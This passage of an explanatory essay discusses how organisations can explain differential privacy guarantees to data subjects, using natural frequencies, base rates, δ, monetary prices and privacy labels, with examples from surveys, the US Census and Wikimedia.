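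The organisation also has to check which definition of ε it used. Some definitions compare a dataset that includes a person with one that leaves them out. Under these definitions, changing an answer from "no" to "yes" counts as one removal and one addition, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Using e^ε instead could make the printed risk far too low.

### A sample notice

A notice for the health survey might read:

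> You will flip a coin in private before you answer. Half the time you will answer truthfully, and the rest of the time a second coin will decide your answer. We will never know which happened. Could your manager find out that you have the illness? National figures suggest that 20 of every 1,000 people have it. About 15 of these 20 will have a "yes" on record, and so will about 245 of the 980 people without the illness. So about 15 of the 260 people with a "yes" have the illness. If your manager saw a "yes" next to your name, your chance of having the illness would look like about 6 in 100, instead of 2 in 100. If your manager saw a "no", it would look like less than 1 in 100. A manager who already suspects you could become much surer. If your chance looked like 50 in 100 before, a "yes" would raise it to 75 in 100. We will ask you this question only once. Our results may change what people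 believe about everyone at the company, whether or not you take part.

This notice is untested. Its wording follows the British experiments on medical problems, in which readers did better when the text named the group behind each number. It also includes the totals, so readers don't have to add anything up. But it contains far more numbers than the CityCar notices, and many people would probably stop reading before the end. An organisation with room for only one paragraph could keep the one comparing 6 in 100 with 2 in 100, though readers would then not see the subgroups that explain those figures.

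### Whose base rate

The 2 in 100 figure is a national average, but a manager usually knows more about a particular worker. Suppose the manager has noticed that a worker takes many sick days and thinks there is a 30% chance that she is ill. Of 1,000 people like her, 300 would be ill, and 225 of those would have a "yes" on record. Of the 700 who are not ill, 175 would also have a "yes" on record. If her recorded answer is "yes", the chance that she is ill is therefore 225 in 400, or about 56 in 100.

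Kazan and colleagues give an example in which the choice makes a similar difference. A technology company protects its user database with a system built on the usual method for training models with differential privacy, and reports an ε of 1.8. About 10% of the population use its services. An observer who knows only this could end up at most about 40% sure that a given person is a user. If the observer starts at 50%, the limit is 86%. (Both limits hold with 95% probability, because the guarantee also has a δ.)

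An organisation that wants people's data will be tempted to choose the lower base rate. For an illness that affects 1 person in 10,000, even an ε of 5 gives a risk of only 146 in 10,000 after a "yes". This looks harmless if the notice gives it only as "about 1 in 100", but printing it beside the original 1 in 10,000 makes the large increase plain. The safest course is to print a second case that starts at 50 in 100, as the sample notice does, because it shows how weak the protection is however rare the illness.

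Knowledge about other people matters less in this survey than knowledge about the worker herself. Each record depends only on one person's answer and coins, so knowing the true answers of the other 999 workers would usually not help a manager learn more from her record. If the survey published a noisy total instead, that knowledge would help a great deal, because hers would be the only unknown answer.

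The exception is when people's answers are connected. Kazan and colleagues warn against treating people as independent if a disease is contagious. Suppose a woman and her husband both work at the company, and either both have the illness or neither does. His record is then evidence about her too. If both have a "yes" on record, each record triples the odds that she is ill, raising them from 1:49 to 9:49. Her risk is now about 16 in 100, well above the 6 in 100 in the notice.

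### Facts about the whole company

The survey might also show that the illness is far more common at this company than nationally. If 100 of the 1,000 workers had it, about 300 would have a "yes" on record instead of 260, and anyone who saw the total could estimate the true rate. The manager would then have reason to raise the estimated chance of illness for every worker from 2 to 10 in 100, including those who refused to answer. For a worker with a "yes" on record, it would be 25 in 100.

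Differential privacy does not prevent this and isn't meant to, just as it isn't meant to hide the link between smoking and cancer. Nissim and colleagues therefore measure a person's risk against what an observer would believe after seeing the same study done without that person's data.

A worker deciding whether to answer can't know this figure, because the study hasn't happened yet. But the limits apply to every baseline, so she can look up several. At ε = 0.01, a baseline of 2% could rise to at most about 2.02%, and a baseline of 3% to at most about 3.03%.

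Their primer also has an early version of the Gertrude life insurance example, in which taking part costs her at most $20. The later version in the Harvard lecture uses an exponent of 2ε instead of ε and gives $40. Doubling the exponent hardly matters at ε = 0.01, but at ε = ln 3 it would mean a factor of nine instead of three.

### Asking again

If the researchers repeated the survey with new coin flips, a worker recorded as "yes" both times would appear about 16% likely to be ill, the same as in the couple example. After five surveys with a "yes" each time, the figure would be 83%. Only about 24 in 100 ill workers would have a "yes" every time, but the limit stated in a notice has to cover them too. The researchers could avoid this problem by keeping each worker's first recorded answer and reusing it.

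Organisations that publish statistics every day face the same problem on a larger scale. Kazan and colleagues consider a subscription service that publishes daily statistics, each causing only a small privacy loss. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a given person subscribes, and who knows about all the other subscribers, could be up to 83% sure after a week and up to 96% sure after a month. The limit passes 99% after 58 days. These upper limits hold with at least 99% probability, and a real observer may never come near them.

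The limit also depends on how the organisation calculates the total privacy loss. In another example, each answer to a query has an ε of 0.05, and the observer again starts at 50%. If the organisation adds up the epsilons, the limit passes 80% after 28 queries. With the same noise, the most precise method Kazan and colleagues consider allows 96 queries before the limit is that high, but with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. Two honest notices about the same system could therefore give quite different risks.

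An organisation can also start with the risk it will accept. Kazan and colleagues describe an agency that publishes monthly statistics on a secret list of people. It wants nobody's apparent chance of being on the list to rise by more than 20 percentage points over a year. That limits the total ε to about 0.81, or 0.068 a month if the agency divides it by 12. With the more precise accounting and a small δ, it can use about 0.135 a month and add roughly half as much noise.

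### δ in plain words

Randomised response and Laplace noise satisfy the definition without exceptions. Many other systems, including the one for the 2020 census, use a looser definition with a δ:

P[M(D1) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D2) in S] + δ

Here δ allows for rare outputs that reveal more than ε permits. Such an output could greatly change an attacker's beliefs, which could not happen without δ. Kazan and colleagues suggest telling non-experts that a large change is "unlikely, but not impossible".

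In a system with ε = ln 3 and a δ of one in a million, the chance that the odds change by more than a factor of three can be greater than one in a million, so δ should not be reported as the chance of such a change. Kazan and colleagues derive a formula for the correct limit. For an observer who starts at 20 in 1,000, the limit is 58 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 99%. Raising that probability to 99,999 in 100,000 raises the limit to about 66 in 1,000.

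A δ that is too large can make the guarantee worthless. One expert whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed suggested a δ of 1/√n for a dataset of n people, which is 1 in 1,000 for a million people. A program that published each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with that δ and an ε of zero, but it would expose about 1,000 of the million people.

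Bell-shaped noise also requires a δ, but it doesn't fail in this way. Terada and colleagues point out that it never gives an observer complete certainty, though ε and δ alone cannot rule that out. So "there is a one-in-a-million chance that we will publish your record" would be false for most systems with a δ of one in a million. A better notice would give the limit on the observer's belief and how often that limit holds.

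### A price instead of a count

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy*, a paper on how to choose ε, translate it into money. Let E be the cost a person can expect from a privacy harm if she stays out of a study, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Taking part multiplies the probability of any such harm by at most e^ε, so the extra expected cost is at most

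(e^ε − 1)·E

The first example concerns smokers who fear that a health insurer will find out that they smoke and charge them $1,274 more a year. With an assumed 20% chance that the insurer finds out anyway, the expected cost E is $254.80. The extra expected cost is then at most about $27 at ε = 0.1 and $510 at ε = ln 3. The formula is useful mainly for small values of ε, since at ε = 2 it gives $1,628, which is more than the smoker could lose.

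Suppose an insurer charges each worker $1,000 multiplied by the chance that the worker is ill. A worker who doesn't take part in the survey pays $20. One whose recorded answer is "yes" pays about $58, and one whose recorded answer is "no" pays about $7. Averaged over the coin flips, a worker with the illness pays about $45 and a worker without it pays slightly less than $20. Both averages are within the $60 that the formula allows. Workers with the illness bear nearly all the cost of taking part, which an average over all workers would conceal.

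A price is useful because people can compare it with what they are offered. Hsu and colleagues use it to find values of ε at which researchers can afford to compensate everyone. In one of their examples, a study of about 20,000 people has a budget of $30,000, which is enough only if E is at most about $182. The smokers' E is higher than that, so the study can't go ahead on those terms.

The price depends on guesses, though. Hsu and colleagues also consider dissidents who use a social network under false names. They put the cost of being unmasked at $100,000 and its probability without the study at 1 in 100,000, so the expected cost E is $1. In one version of the study, with 1.3 million people and ε = 1.5, each person would receive about $3.50. The same risk is harder to dismiss when it is given as counts. Without the study, about 13 of the 1.3 million people would be unmasked, and with it,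 at most about 58 would be. Few dissidents would think $3.50 a fair price for that added risk, even if the expected cost is correct.

### What experts want on a label

A notice about risk still leaves out much of what determines the protection. Dibia and colleagues asked their twelve experts what a standard privacy label should contain, and then whether each item mattered to the general public. Each expert commented only on some of the items:

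| Item | Matters to the public | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 | 2 |
| Unit of privacy | 6 | 2 |
| Local or central collection | 3 | 0 |
| Results of test attacks | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the data | 2 | 3 |
| δ | 1 | 2 |
| Type of noise or algorithm | 0 | 4 |
| Formal interpretation of the guarantee | 0 | 1 |

The unit of privacy is what the guarantee protects, such as everything about a person or only one day's activity. Seven experts said people often overlook it. One complained that companies promise protection for each user when they mean each device. Someone with a phone and a laptop would then have two guarantees, and an observer who could link the devices might learn more about that person than one would expect from either ε alone.

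Ten of the experts liked the researchers' proposal for a two-layer label, with a summary for everyone in the first layer and the technical details in the second. Some suggested colours or grades for ε, like the letters on energy labels. These would be quick to read, but someone would first have to decide which values get an A, and the experts disagreed widely about which values are normal.

The last row of the table counts against the sample notice, since a natural frequency is also an interpretation of the guarantee. But the row gives only one expert's opinion, and that expert was thinking of the error rates of statistical tests, which are much harder to explain than 15 people out of 260. The study asked experts what they would put on a label and did not test a label on the public.

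### How labels fared with lay people

*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) tested labels in a scenario where a non-profit asks patients for their medical records. The label was a table of five groups who might want to see a patient's information: hackers, police with a court order, the non-profit's employees, its research partners and readers of its published charts. For each group, it stated whether they "might" or "will not" be able to see the information, with and without differential privacy.

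The researchers first interviewed 24 Americans about early designs. They dropped their diagrams after five of the eight people who saw the diagrams called them confusing. They then surveyed 698 people. Each person read one of eight explanations, which described either local or central collection, and answered five true-or-false questions about who could learn their medical history.

People who saw a label, with or without text, got about one more question right than those who read the verbal notice by Xiong and colleagues. None of the explanations without a label did significantly better than that notice. One combined a metaphor about disguises with a short account of the method, and it made people feel they understood more without improving their answers. Adding an account of the method to the label raised trust in the organisation. No explanation significantly changed how many people were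 willing to share.

The questions covered the same five groups as the label, so the test favoured the label. Smart and colleagues admit this but argue that data subjects need these facts. Their argument is fair for the difference between local and central collection, which readers of earlier notices had not understood.

The label is weak because it treats protection as all or nothing. Smart and colleagues assumed a small ε and left it off the label. In the health survey, the worker would read that a hacker "will not be able to see your information". That is true of her real answer, but the hacker could still raise her apparent risk from 2 to 6 in 100. At ε = 5, the label would be the same, but her apparent risk could reach 75 in 100. A label could list who sees what and add one count for each group that sees noisy data. Smart and colleagues recommend research on such combinations.

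### What organisations publish now

Organisations that want to tell data subjects about ε have no standard form to follow. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that details of real systems reach the public mainly through technical papers, blog posts and talks, each with its own conventions. Their proposed public registry has three levels of openness, and the lowest requires only basic facts such as the organisation's name and the purpose of the data. An organisation could therefore register a system without giving its ε. This makes joining easier, which matters because the specialists they interviewed worried about the effort and risk of publishing such choices.

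Even a published ε can be ambiguous. The US Census Bureau's press release on the 2020 redistricting data listed a total of 19.61, but its budget document listed 17.44. Terada and colleagues traced the difference to the order of the calculation. The Bureau got the higher figure by converting the budgets for people and housing into epsilons separately and then adding them, and the lower one by combining the budgets before converting. Both figures describe the same noise, but under the higher one an observer's odds could grow almost nine times as much.

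The choice of δ makes a larger difference. With a simple conversion formula, the Bureau's combined budget gives an ε of 18.2 at its δ of 1 in 10 billion. At a δ of 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives about 13.6. An organisation could therefore make its protection look stronger by choosing a larger δ, without adding any noise.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published differentially private counts of page views by country since 2023, counting at most ten different pages per device per day. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote explanations of these data for analysts rather than Wikipedia's readers, and tested them on 15 people with data science experience. The differentially private counts were more accurate than an older version that used rounding, and several participants wrongly took this as a sign of weaker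 privacy. Since people with data science experience made this mistake, data subjects may well make it too if a notice advertises accuracy to them.

For models trained with differential privacy, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends publishing μ, the distance between two bell curves of outputs. It names two audiences: regulators who set limits, and the researchers and engineers who build the systems. Data subjects would need μ converted into frequencies. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 20 in every 1,000 patients, using bell-shaped noise with μ = 1. If a patient's record was used, then in 95 of 100 possible outcomes an observer could put the chance that it was used at no more than about 148 in 1,000. In the other five, the figure could be higher.
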